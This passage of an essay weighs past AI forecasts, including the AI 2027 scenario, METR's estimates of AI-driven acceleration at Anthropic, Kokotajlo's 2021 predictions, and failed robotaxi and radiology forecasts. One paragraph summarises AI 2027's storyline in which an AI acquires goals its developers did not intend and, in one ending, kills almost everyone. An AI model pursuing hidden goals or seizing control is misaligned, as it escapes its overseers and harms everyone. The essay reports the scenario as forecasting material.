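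This way of forecasting is much older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and applied the same law to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but coal production did not keep doubling.

Sceptics have also made forecasting errors. Theodore Modis, who has spent decades fitting S-curves to technologies, argued that growth always levels off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 percent of people. In the United States it is now around 92 percent and still rising. Modis was right that growth in the number of users had to stop, since users can't outnumber people, but his estimate of the ceiling was too low. METR cites this problem as its reason for not fitting an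 S-curve to time horizons. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute about AI is mostly about history rather than technology. Innovations, they say, either outpace their bottlenecks, keep level with them or fall behind. Each side assumes one of these patterns and can find a period of history that fits it. They think the burden of proof is heaviest for people who call a transformation inevitable, and much lighter for those who call it likely, because a claim of inevitability requires showing that non-biological intelligence is possible, that the trend will last and that nothing will interrupt it.

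They are probably right about predictions that cover a century or all of history. But they go too far when they suggest that questions about AI's future may never have an answer, because some forecasts with dates have already failed.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland and three others. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Most of its events have dates, so readers can compare them with what actually happens.

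The scenario AI 2027 begins in 2025 with AI agents that are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026, coding agents at OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, make its progress on algorithms 50 percent faster than it would be without AI. In January 2027 a better model raises that to three times the speed without AI, and Chinese spies steal the model a month later. By March, AI outperforms the best human programmers, and progress is four times as fast. By September, hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI do the research themselves, and the AI has acquired goals that its developers didn't intend. The company's researchers find signs of this, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps going for fear of falling behind China, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system that people can control, which leaves a small group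 with enormous power.

In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. If it continued at that rate, the same events would happen later. The superhuman programmer would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027, and the events predicted for the end of 2027 would happen in about May 2029.

At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than their earlier one had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, then moved the dates earlier and estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Two large revisions in opposite directions within months suggest that readers shouldn't put much weight on any particular year.

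Naam reads a chart that accompanied *AI 2027* as predicting that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. On METR's new tasks, the best models now complete work that takes people about a week. Going from one week to two months requires task length to double three times, which would take about 11 months at the reported pace, so by this measure AI is roughly a year behind the scenario.

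AI may be closer to the forecast schedule in research. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data, and published their findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, measured by the company's own index of benchmark results. METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3. It attributes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, a larger effect than Anthropic had previously reported.

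In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges the doubling to be several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. But the two figures measure different things. The scenario's multipliers cover only better algorithms, which *AI 2027* treats as about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration and affects only algorithms, then algorithms are improving about 2.4 times as fast as they would without AI. That lies between the scenario's 1.5 in early 2026 and its 3 in January 2027, so the scenario would be roughly on schedule. But by the same calculation, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.5 to 4.2, which covers the scenario's values from early 2026 to spring 2027.

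Outsiders can't check METR's estimate either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers. Naam also mentions an analysis by Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, says it is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved.

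### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo had published an earlier year-by-year forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It described the future he considered most plausible.

| Kokotajlo's account in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2023, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | OpenAI's Sam Altman said GPT-4, released in 2023, had cost more than $100 million |
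| In 2025, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022 |
| In 2026, the age of the AI assistant begins | Chatbots reached a mass audience in 2023, and agents that carry out long tasks spread in 2025 and 2026 |
| By the middle of the decade, propaganda and censorship by AI divide the internet into separate political territories | China's internet was already separate, but people in Western countries still mostly share the same platforms |

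His most important prediction, which few people shared in 2021, was correct. Companies spent vastly more on language models, and the models became useful assistants. AI learned to play the game Diplomacy well about three years earlier than he predicted. His largest error was to assume that once AI could produce cheap, effective propaganda, it would soon reorganise public life, and much less of that has happened.

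His success is a reason to take *AI 2027* more seriously, though not a very strong one. Thousands of people made predictions about AI in 2021, and we remember his because it did well. *AI 2027* also depends on AI taking over its own development, and his earlier scenario didn't test his judgement about that.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute survey, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its more recent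 panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

Even people who study these trends for a living have been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and in March she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Astra reportedly completes week-long tasks, which would put the horizon at about the top of her range, although METR measured Astra on a different set of tasks.

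Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on every benchmark since 2022 could still have been right about GDP. In Karger and colleagues' survey, even economists who assumed superhuman AI forecast growth of about 3.5 percent.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able within 20 years to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they could do very little of it. In the late 1950s he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took about 40. Both forecasts came soon after programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles. Recognising a cup or walking across a room turned out to be much harder for machines, although it had seemed natural to expect that a machine able to do what clever people find difficult would soon manage what everyone finds easy.

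Driverless cars show how long the last part of a job can take. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, so the forecast was wrong about the date and scale, but not about whether the technology could work. A car that needs help once every 1,000 miles looks finished in a demonstration but is of little use as a taxi with nobody at the wheel. The remaining errors come from rare situations that engineers may have to discover one at a time.

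AI has not caused the predicted job losses in radiology, although it now matches or beats specialists at a number of narrow tasks, such as spotting pneumonia. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay had risen by 48 percent in ten years. One study she cites found that radiologists spend only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many patients, but doctors order more scans when scans are cheaper and faster.

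We can't tell from these examples how often forecasts err in either direction, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. But the recent forecasts that underestimated progress were about tests with clear right answers, while the ones that overestimated it, about cars and radiologists, were about whole jobs in which mistakes can do serious harm. The same person can make both errors, for example by expecting hospitals to do more with next year's model than they will, while still underestimating how capable it will be.

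### What two years of evidence can separate

AI has kept improving since 2024, so the sceptics who expected an early plateau were wrong. Predictions of the fastest social change have also failed, since nothing like a general replacement of workers has happened.

The same evidence does little to show which of the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios is most likely, because nearly all the differences between them come after 2027. Korinek and colleagues note that muted effects on jobs are equally consistent with AI's effects staying modest permanently and with AI being at the very beginning of an extreme change.

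Their starting values show why. In mid-2026 AI takes part in 1.4 percent of the economy's work, so the short formula for TFP gives a total gain so far of

0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0025

or 0.25 percent, if we use the modest scenario's gain per task. With the extreme scenario's starting gain of 0.45, the result is 0.38 percent. The two differ by about an eighth of a percentage point, spread over several years. Annual GDP growth fell by more than half a point between 2024 and 2025 for reasons that probably had little to do with AI, and statisticians often revise their growth figures by more than an eighth of a point.

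Flat economic figures in 2026 are therefore very weak evidence that AI will have little effect, and no evidence that it will have a large one, since they would look the same if AI never did much. By 2030, the effect would be obvious in the extreme scenario, with growth at 15.4 percent. In the modest scenario, growth would be 2.4 percent instead of 2.0, and economists might still disagree about whether AI was the cause.
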